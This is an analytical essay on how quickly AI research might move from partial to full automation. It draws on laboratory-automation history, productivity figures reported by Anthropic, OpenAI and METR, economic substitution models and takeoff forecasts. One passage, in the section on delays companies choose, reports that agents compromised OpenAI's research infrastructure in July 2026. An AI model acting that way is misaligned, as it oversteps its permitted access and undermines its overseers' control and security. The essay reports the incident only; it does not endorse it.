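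An older model, Claude Opus 4.5, lost a similar proportion of its efficiency, so there is no sign yet that models improve more slowly when the scoring is hidden. If their efficiency keeps doubling every three months either way, losing half of it would set them back only three months.

Choosing a research direction is harder than this, because there may be no agreed score to hide. Anthropic and *AutoResearch AI* both find that current systems are worse at choosing problems and abandoning dead ends than at carrying out experiments. The *TasteVal* transcripts also show weaknesses in judging results. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results.

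Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. None of the 540 solutions by models that they classified contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' solutions didn't either, so the tasks probably didn't require a new component.

Some of these weaknesses may not last. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* describes asking models to recreate a program of about 500 lines from an old paper on evolving three-dimensional shapes. The models had trouble installing a standard image model, fixing their own mistakes and judging how the shapes looked. The author expected them to overcome all three problems within a year, but didn't predict the same for coming up with simple, neat ideas.

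New human tasks could also appear as AI takes over the old ones. Toner and colleagues call this the "expanding pie" model. Something similar happened in genetics, where cheap sequencing gave researchers thousands of variants to interpret. If AI research follows this pattern, AI could quickly remove every bottleneck known today and still leave people with work to do.

It will be hard to tell in advance whether optimists or sceptics are right, because optimists can blame a model's failures on poor software tools and sceptics can say that the tasks it succeeded at were easy ones. Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little evidence about the most senior research tasks, such as setting priorities, until shortly before full automation.

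### A company where people only approve large training runs

In a hypothetical company, AI systems do all the research and people only approve each large training run. A run takes 90 days, the AI systems prepare the next one in the meantime, and approval takes three days. Removing the approval would shorten the 93-day cycle by only 3%, so this partly automated company already works at nearly the speed of a fully automated one.

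If better methods cut training to nine days, the same approval would take a quarter of the cycle. The company would have more reason to drop the approval, or to approve several runs in advance within agreed limits.

Three days may also be too short for a meaningful review. Suppose the AI systems make 10,000 changes between runs, and a person needs ten minutes to understand each one. A team of 40 would need a full working week to review them all. With ten times as many changes, the same team would need ten weeks, and review would become a serious bottleneck unless people stopped reading most of the changes. Anthropic has already found that human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code increased.

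The laboratory record is little help in predicting how long this company would stay partly automated. Its managers could remove the last human step in an afternoon, or a law could keep that step in place for decades. In practice, it would depend on how much the managers valued control and trusted the AI systems, and on what their competitors were doing.

### A company where people only choose research directions

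At another company, AI systems design, run and interpret every experiment and approve the training runs. People only choose which directions to pursue. Suppose choosing a direction takes four weeks, and exploring it used to take 26. AI systems cut the exploration to one week, so the whole process takes five weeks instead of 30 and is six times faster. Even if exploration took no time, the process would be only 7.5 times faster than it was originally.

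People could instead choose ten directions in the same four weeks and have AI systems explore them all at once. That would take ten times as much compute and leave less time to think about each choice. As with drug screening, this would not help much unless small experiments reliably showed which directions were worth continuing.

Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even if it never learned to choose research directions well, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and each researcher could direct far more of that work than before. This seems plausible, and it means the second company could make rapid progress for years without becoming fully automated.

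To become fully automated without losing quality, the company would need an AI system that chose directions at least as well as its people did. Finding out whether it had one might take a long time. Suppose 40% of the directions people choose succeed, compared with 50% of those the AI system chooses. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, the company would have to try about 385 directions from each. If it tried 20 a year from each, that would take 19 years.

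Faster research would shorten the wait. If the company could try 385 directions from each in a year, it would have its answer in one year instead of 19. But this works only if cheap experiments can show whether a direction succeeds, because no company could carry out hundreds of large training runs to settle the question. A company under competitive pressure might also hand over the decision on much weaker evidence.

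The laboratory record is more relevant to this company, but the best comparison is with how drug companies choose which compounds to take forward. The company's problem has little in common with robots jamming or running out of pipette tips.

### Which premises survive

All four premises need to be weakened:

1. Laboratories with money and good reasons to automate often still needed people decades later. The length of the delay doesn't carry over to companies that are trying much harder to remove human steps.
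2. The five causes were real, but physical matter was behind much of the trouble with set-up, faults and handoffs. Poor tests and mistaken conclusions had other causes.
3. AI research shares the difficulty of checking results and choosing directions, and its largest experiments are slow. It has much less trouble with set-up and ordinary faults, and almost none with moving materials.
4. AI systems can probably reduce set-up work and faults much faster than laboratories did. It is still unclear whether they will be as quick to take over decisions whose results take months or years to appear.

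The weaker premises support a weaker conclusion, which is that the gap between partial and full automation could be long if choosing directions and checking results remain difficult for AI, or if people decide to keep those tasks. The gap could also be short. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, considered possible bottlenecks in data, compute and experiments. Its researchers didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which tasks are likely to stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow research.

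## What partial automation has done inside AI companies

AI companies now publish figures on how far they have automated their own work. Three of these are easy to confuse: the share of code that AI writes, the share of research work that AI leads, and how much faster research advances.

Suppose a project takes a researcher 100 hours, including 30 hours of writing code. If AI wrote 90% of that code in no time, the project would take 73 hours. The company could truthfully report that AI wrote 90% of the code, that AI led none of the project, and that the project went about 1.4 times faster.

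Anthropic has a recent estimate for each of the three:

| Quantity | Latest figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that Claude writes | Over 90% in September 2026 | Anthropic's count of code contributions |
| Share of AI R&D that Claude leads | 26% in August 2026 | Ratings by Anthropic's own models |
| Speed at which models improve | About twice the pace before October 2025 | METR's analysis of test scores and internal data |

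### The code that AI writes

The earlier figure of more than 80%, for May 2026, is the share of lines merged into production that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its attribution software misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines not attributed to Claude include code that ordinary programs generate automatically. Company leaders had already been quoting 90% or more, but that included scripts and experimental code. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September. Some of the rise since May may therefore come from a different way of counting.

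The amount of code has grown even more than Claude's share of it. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to the filing, the third-quarter figure was over 45 times the 2024 level.

These figures suggest that people write less of the code than the percentages imply. If Claude wrote 80% of the code in the second quarter, the other 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. In the third quarter, the remaining 10% would be about 4.5 times that output. Engineers are surely not typing several times as much as before, so most of the remainder is probably automatically generated code or work by Claude that Anthropic failed to attribute.

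Google has also announced figures for AI-written code, and TechSpot describes boasting about these figures as a new fashion among technology firms. A figure for all of Google would be a poor guide to research at Google DeepMind, because most of Google's programmers work on other things.

### From more code to more research

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the increase still implies a large gain. If each line is as useful and concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. Others at METR disagree.

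The size of the gain depends on how easily code can replace other research work. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding took no time, they could do twice as many projects and would produce only twice as much code. To produce eight times as much code, they would have to do eight times as many projects, which would be possible only if AI had sped up the other work too.

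But researchers can also use extra code to save thought, for instance by testing five ideas instead of working out which one is best. A common formula called Cobb–Douglas allows for this. If code and other work matter equally, research output is the square root of the product of the two. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

That result falls quickly if the extra code is less useful. If only a quarter of the lines are as useful as the old ones and the rest are useless, researchers have twice as much useful code, and their output rises by a factor of only 1.4. In the discussion of Kwa's note, one commenter describes testing more product ideas more quickly but finding good ones about as often as before.

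### The research that AI leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly report how much of their AI R&D is done by AI, how they divide their compute, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

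Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and they might give too much credit to other versions of Claude. A constant bias would affect the 26% much more than the trend, since it would have inflated February's figure as well. But if Anthropic changed the rating model or its instructions in between, that change could account for some of the rise.

The fraction of work done by AI can be misleading even when it is accurate. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls it a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. At Anthropic, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that greatly reduced one kind of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, so without Claude, probably nobody would have.

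Suppose people do 100 units of research, and AI adds 35 units of low-priority work that nobody would otherwise have done. AI then does 35 of the 135 units, or 26%, but the original research goes no faster.

OpenAI reports that its research organization's agents worked fewer total hours than its people until June 2026. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) puts the ratio at Anthropic at six to one by August, counting only agents that employees used interactively.

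By these figures, agents did about three quarters of all working hours at OpenAI and six sevenths at Anthropic, far more than the 26% of research that Claude led. An agent can spend hours on something a person would have done in minutes or not at all, and it may need a person to correct it. At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

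### METR's experiments with software developers

A controlled experiment can show whether AI makes people faster without relying on their own impressions. In 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

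The developers in that experiment used AI tools from early 2025, so it is now mainly useful as a warning about self-reports. In newer data that METR (2026) discussed in February, developers from the first trial now seemed to need about 18% less time with AI, although the range of uncertainty still included no effect.

METR thought the new data probably understated the benefit of AI. Some developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant working without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, so the experiment was missing many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR decided to change the experiment's design because comparing work with and without AI becomes harder as people come to depend on the tools.

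Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's judgement. METR (2026) tried to improve the questions in its May 2026 survey by separating speed from value. If a developer uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take, the work is ten times faster, but the nine extra charts may be worth very little to the team.

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. It asked about the kinds of project they would have done anyway, which helps to exclude extra low-value work. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings on self-reports.

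Anthropic's risk report in February had relied mainly on a much smaller survey, of 16 staff members by METR's account, because Claude had reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomous work. In its review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the small sample, the wording of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

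### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

The best public estimate of overall speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks on it, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team examined test results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

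METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The main public evidence is how fast Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, has risen over time.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of today's acceleration to help from AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% estimate is right, progress without AI's help would now be about 1.2 times its old pace.

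The doubling is uncertain. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. The tasks mostly have clear answers, so models may not be improving as quickly at messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

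Including unreleased internal models makes it hard to argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could make that argument. Including the internal models also raises the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9.

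Anthropic's position has moved in the same direction. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR disagreed slightly in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

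By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company's safety policy defines this as models improving twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

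### Why researchers may be ten times faster

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it has probably sped up researchers by much more than that. Cotra's argument starts from the two ways models improve: companies train with more compute, and researchers find methods that achieve more with the same compute.

Suppose compute and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If the total rises to four but compute grows no faster than before, better methods must contribute three units, so researchers must be improving them three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it.

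Finding those methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra applies the square-root formula again, weighting the two equally. If compute grows no faster than before, tripling the pace of discovery takes nine times as much effective labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Working faster also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra settles on a very uncertain figure of about ten.

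Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. The agreement with the calculation is encouraging, but self-reports have been too high before, and the calculation is sensitive to its assumptions. For example, if labour had a weight of two thirds in the formula and compute one third, tripling the pace would take only about five times as much labour.

In this model, making people ten times faster has only doubled the rate at which AI systems improve. Limited compute accounts for most of the gap between the two speedups. Anthropic's researchers have to wait for experiments to run however fast they design them, just as Ginkgo's scientists had to wait for their plates to incubate.

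### Where the work has moved

Code review was one of the first bottlenecks at Anthropic, so the company automated part of it. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it enters the main codebase. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it found about a third of the bugs that had later caused incidents on the Claude website. That is useful because engineers had missed these bugs, but someone else would still have to find the other two thirds.

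The problem extends beyond code. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck for what agents can produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents write, and the whole week if the agents wrote twice as much. In response, employees have built tools to track their agents and spend time monitoring them. Managers now hire a smaller share of junior technical staff and put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement.

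Anthropic also describes a rapid increase in new initiatives, tools and simulations, and says it has far more of them than it can pursue.

AI has also removed some bottlenecks. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents got better at fixing these problems, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Questions in a main internal support channel also declined. OpenAI did not need a separate project to automate this support, because researchers already had agents that could provide it.

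It is less clear how much a shortage of compute now slows OpenAI. The number of experiments per researcher who ran any reached a record in August 2026, but the company's compute had also grown a lot. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

People still choose most of the research directions. High-level planning makes up a very small fraction of what OpenAI's agents write. This would probably be true even if the agents did a lot of planning, because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the code for the next project might take thousands of lines.

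METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but outsiders can't examine its reasons in detail because Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. That analysis would have been especially useful for comparing AI companies with laboratories.

### Automated researchers on well-measured problems

AI agents do best when somebody has already chosen a problem and a way to measure success. In one of Anthropic's regular tests, Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The starting code left a lot of room for improvement, so the speedup on real training runs would be much smaller.

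A more open-ended project tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap was closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

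In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested agents on ten known faults in AI models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, the agents proposed training methods and data that would improve several safety scores at once without making the model much less capable.

The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults and beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to longer test conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. This makes it less likely that the agents had merely found tricks for raising particular scores.

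Chen and colleagues also gave some agents the human researchers' ideas to start from, and those agents did no better than the others. For problems like these, people may have little left to contribute once they have built the tests. But the team chose faults that public benchmarks could already measure. For a fault that nobody knows how to measure, someone would first have to notice it and work out what to test.

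### Judging which research is worth doing

Anthropic has tried to measure judgement using real research sessions. It found 129 moments where a researcher had taken a detour. It then gave Claude only the work up to each of those points and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which was also given the session's outcome, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

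Anthropic had picked these moments because the researchers made mistakes in them, which favored the model. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the judge would have preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion about 42% of the time. That is close enough to half for the suggestions to be useful, particularly if a person can look at both options.

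Judging whole research proposals seems harder. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers estimated that people would score 77%, so even experts often disagree about which research is worth doing.

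The test had only 92 pairs, so a score of 60% is uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction, and the best model may have been little better than chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These models had improved greatly at other tasks but showed no sign of improvement on this one, although the test is too small to rule out modest progress.

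This seems to conflict with Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that the best model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. The difference is probably feedback, since the models in those tests were given the results of their experiments, whereas a model judging a proposal in *TASTE* was never given the results of the proposed research. Companies may therefore be able to automate the choice of the next experiment well before the choice of next year's research programme.

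### Delays that companies choose

Some delays come from security problems rather than limits on what AI can do. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, on the latest models it planned to release. During those weeks, it used most of the computing for its Astra models to test the new safety and security measures.

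On 7 August, OpenAI added further restrictions because Astra might have critical abilities in cyberattacks. Over the next week, computing for Astra models in this kind of training fell by 59%. Computing for other models rose by 17%, making up for about 85% of the fall. Researchers had other uses for the chips, so the restrictions changed what they worked on but left few chips idle.

Anthropic has also chosen to wait, postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026 and said that no incident had prompted it. Smaller experiments are continuing.

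As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. How much this slows research depends on how much each new model helps. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 60 days, and each makes its research 10% faster than the last. Using the old model for the first 14 days would reduce the research it gets done by about 2%. If each new model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would reduce it by about 12%.

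These waits resemble the approvals that laboratories deliberately leave to people, but AI companies are under more pressure to drop them. Anthropic says it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but warns that if it paused alone, this would mainly change which company leads.

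## Turning the record into estimates of speed

A forecaster could use the laboratory record as a base rate, by finding out how long other processes took to go from partly to fully automated and assuming that AI R&D will take about as long. The starting dates are fairly easy to find. Hospitals, for example, have been able to buy automatic blood analysers since 1957. It is harder to say how much of the work machines do now, because nobody has measured it the same way for every process. The table gives the closest available figures.

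| Process | First useful automation | A rough measure of automation since then | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital blood tests | 1957 | Software released 71% of results at a Turkish hospital | Collect samples, review unusual results |
| DNA sequencing | 1986 | Sequencing made up 88% of the cost of a French diagnostic test in 2018 | Supply the machines, interpret the variants |
| Self-driving laboratories | 1988 | About 96% of samples or tasks at the A-Lab had no exception | Set goals, restock, clear faults, check conclusions |
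| Drug screening | Mid-1990s | Manual benches still account for over 95% of drug companies' laboratory spending, by Ginkgo's estimate | Choose the protein, design the test, do most of the follow-up |

The estimated delay before full automation depends almost entirely on what "fully automated" means. If it means that a machine can measure a loaded sample without help, all four processes were fully automated from the start, so the delay was zero. If it means that no step needs a person, none of the four has been fully automated in a combined 178 years or so. Under this stricter definition, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, gives any given process about a 5% chance of becoming fully automated in the next ten years.

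The estimate also depends on which cases are counted. Passenger elevators once had operators and now run without them, so adding elevators to the list would give it one success. A forecaster could also count the alignment of DNA reads as a separate process, which software does without help. Full automation is common for single steps and rare for whole projects. AI R&D is a whole project, which favours the longer delays. But no field of research has been fully automated, so a base rate drawn from research alone would be zero regardless of what AI could do.

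### How easily labour can replace compute

Economists instead model what happens to output when one input grows much faster than another. In AI research, the inputs are compute and labour, and AI agents could supply huge quantities of labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

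For research output R, labour L and compute C, with equal weights, the usual formula is:

Rᵏ = ½Lᵏ + ½Cᵏ, where k = (σ − 1)/σ

If σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square-root formula that Cotra used to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers work. Suppose labour grows and compute stays the same:

| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
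| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double output, and the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with half the work automated. At an elasticity above 1, extra labour can raise output without limit.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. The size of this response gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which would make labour a good substitute for compute.

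The other estimate replaces raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. If compute becomes 10 times cheaper but the largest models need 100 times as much of it, an experiment at that size costs 10 times as much as before. On this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to staff, but the companies did not shift from experiments to staff. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

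Which estimate is more relevant depends on whether small experiments can substitute for large ones. If results at a thousandth of full size reliably hold at full size, the compute for one full-sized experiment is enough for 1,000 tests.

The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They had only one figure for how a company divided its compute, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied it to every company and year, in effect assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, which could badly distort the near-zero estimate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, although the two figures may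 be based on different definitions of experiments. The higher elasticity is also uncertain, because pricing compute another way lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89.

### Weak links in the whole economy

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the same kind of formula for the tasks that make up an economy. It sets the elasticity between tasks at 0.3, so each task is a "weak link" that can hold back the rest. If machines became infinitely good at a third of the economy's work, output would rise by less than 20%. With an elasticity of 0.75, output would more than triple.

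In the model, a company gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes cheaper than a person. The company gains nothing at that moment, because the costs are equal, but it gains later as the machine keeps improving faster than a person would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' share of US business tasks rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, and that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

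The shares come from asking ChatGPT which tasks had been automated and when, a method the paper calls a "heroic measurement". If automation had gone half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, the lower bound on the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then project the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. Infinite income is not a literal forecast, but it shows how much depends on the last few tasks. In the slower projection, an economy where people always do 3% of tasks looks the same for 75 years as one that eventually automates everything, so even decades of data might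 not show which one we live in.

The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that automation will happen earlier than Jones allows, and predicts economic growth of at least 30% by 2040. In the version of Jones's paper that the post discusses, the fastest case reaches 13% by then.

These projections are a better guide to how quickly the whole economy will change than to how quickly AI companies will. Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of tasks as everything else, so machines take over research no sooner than other work, such as plumbing, but AI companies are trying to automate their own research first. Still, the weak links could be within research itself. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that a computer can calculate very quickly while people still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

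### Whether better software can keep speeding itself up

The opposing case starts from the fact that AI research improves the AI that does the research. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organization, suppose that AI has already taken over AI research and ask what happens if the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. But each improvement uses up an idea, which makes the next one harder to find.

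Their result depends on the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If the returns are 1.2, doubling the effort makes the software 2.3 times as efficient, which supplies more than enough AI labour for the next doubling, and progress accelerates. If the returns are 0.8, efficiency rises only 1.7 times and progress slows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published estimates. Davidson and Houlden estimate 1.2 from computer vision, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Eth and Davidson give a range of 1 to 4. Other researchers estimate 0.83 from computer chess.

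In Tadepalli's own model, research can keep accelerating without full automation if AI improves fast enough in both capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do, and efficiency, meaning how much it gets done with each unit of compute. If only efficiency improved, the tasks people still do would be the bottleneck. Greater capability without greater efficiency would spread the same compute over more tasks.

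Tadepalli estimates capability using METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work that still needed people. The returns on capability are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The returns on efficiency are 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli says this is not the probability that it will happen.

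The model probably makes capability look too easy to achieve, because it measures a task's difficulty by its length. Choosing a research direction may take an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a month of programming. Tadepalli also counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for their experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's estimate near zero is right, limited compute for experiments would stop the acceleration.

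Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each improvement in AI speeds up the research behind the next one. They calculate that for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI R&D at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. They published this in September 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

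They also warn that an acceleration may be only a "growth spurt". If a piece of code runs at half the chip's maximum speed, AI can make it at most twice as fast, however capable the AI is. A company could improve many such pieces quickly and then slow down again.

### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the gap to be short. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down much. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human researchers in the world, working without AI. A company could reach that point and still keep its human researchers, since people and AI together might do better than AI alone.

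This forecast has changed several times. AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, "AI 2027", described a takeoff during 2027. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. METR then published its assessment of Anthropic, which by the group's calculation implies that AI's contribution to progress is five months ahead of the scenario.

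Their original method extrapolated the time horizon, and the result depended heavily on whether each doubling would come faster than the last. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that one parameter could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge this weakness and now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how often the speed-up minus one doubles. An engineer who works three times as fast with AI today would work five times as fast after one doubling and nine times after two. The speed-up is easier to interpret than the time horizon, but it relies on estimates of engineers' productivity, which have often been wrong.

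Another input is "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the group's model by separating judgement that AI can practise from judgement that it can't. A company soon finds out whether a result from a small model carries over to a large one, but takes much longer to learn whether a better test score makes the model more useful. If AI improves equally fast at both kinds of judgement, the adapted model puts the arrival of AI that outperforms top human experts in June 2027. If AI improves at one sixth of that speed on the kind with slower feedback, the date is February 2029.

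A sixfold difference in the most uncertain input therefore changes the forecast date by only 20 months. This is good evidence that the forecast doesn't depend on that input alone, but weaker evidence that the date is right, because both versions use the same assumptions about compute and about how the rest of the research speeds up.

### Whether "AI 2027" is a bet against Amdahl's law

The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues from the scenario's own numbers. The scenario's forecasters guessed how long each step would take people working without AI or extra compute, then divided that time by how much AI would speed them up. The last column below shows the result of that division. The scenario's times are shorter because the speed-up would grow during each step.

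| Step | People alone | Speed-up at the start | Time at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 times | 8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times | 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence at everything | 95 years | 250 times | 5 months |

More than a century of work therefore takes less than two years. The essay objects that speed-ups this large require AI to accelerate almost all of the work. If even 1% of it stayed at its old speed, the final step alone would take more than 11 months.

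Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied that the scenario defines each milestone by AI's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman AI researcher has to beat people at every task in AI research, including whichever one would otherwise be the bottleneck, so Amdahl's law would no longer limit the speedup.

*Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* accepts this and withdraws the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but suggests that such demanding milestones might take longer to reach. This seems right, because the definition moves the bottleneck from the period after the milestone to the period before it, between partial and full automation.

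They still disagreed about how quickly AI will improve at messy tasks with no clear measure of success, and about whether better judgement can make up for limited compute. A commenter thought that excellent research taste could make experiments more than 100 times as useful for the same compute. The commenter imagined an AI company with 300 mediocre researchers who think 100 times more slowly than usual. It would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI with the same chips, so much faster and better researchers should make much faster progress. The author found this helpful but worried about activities other than thinking, coding and analysing data. Slow researchers would also leave chips idle, and the thought experiment doesn't show that the gains continue once faster researchers are using all the chips.

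### What experts expect to see

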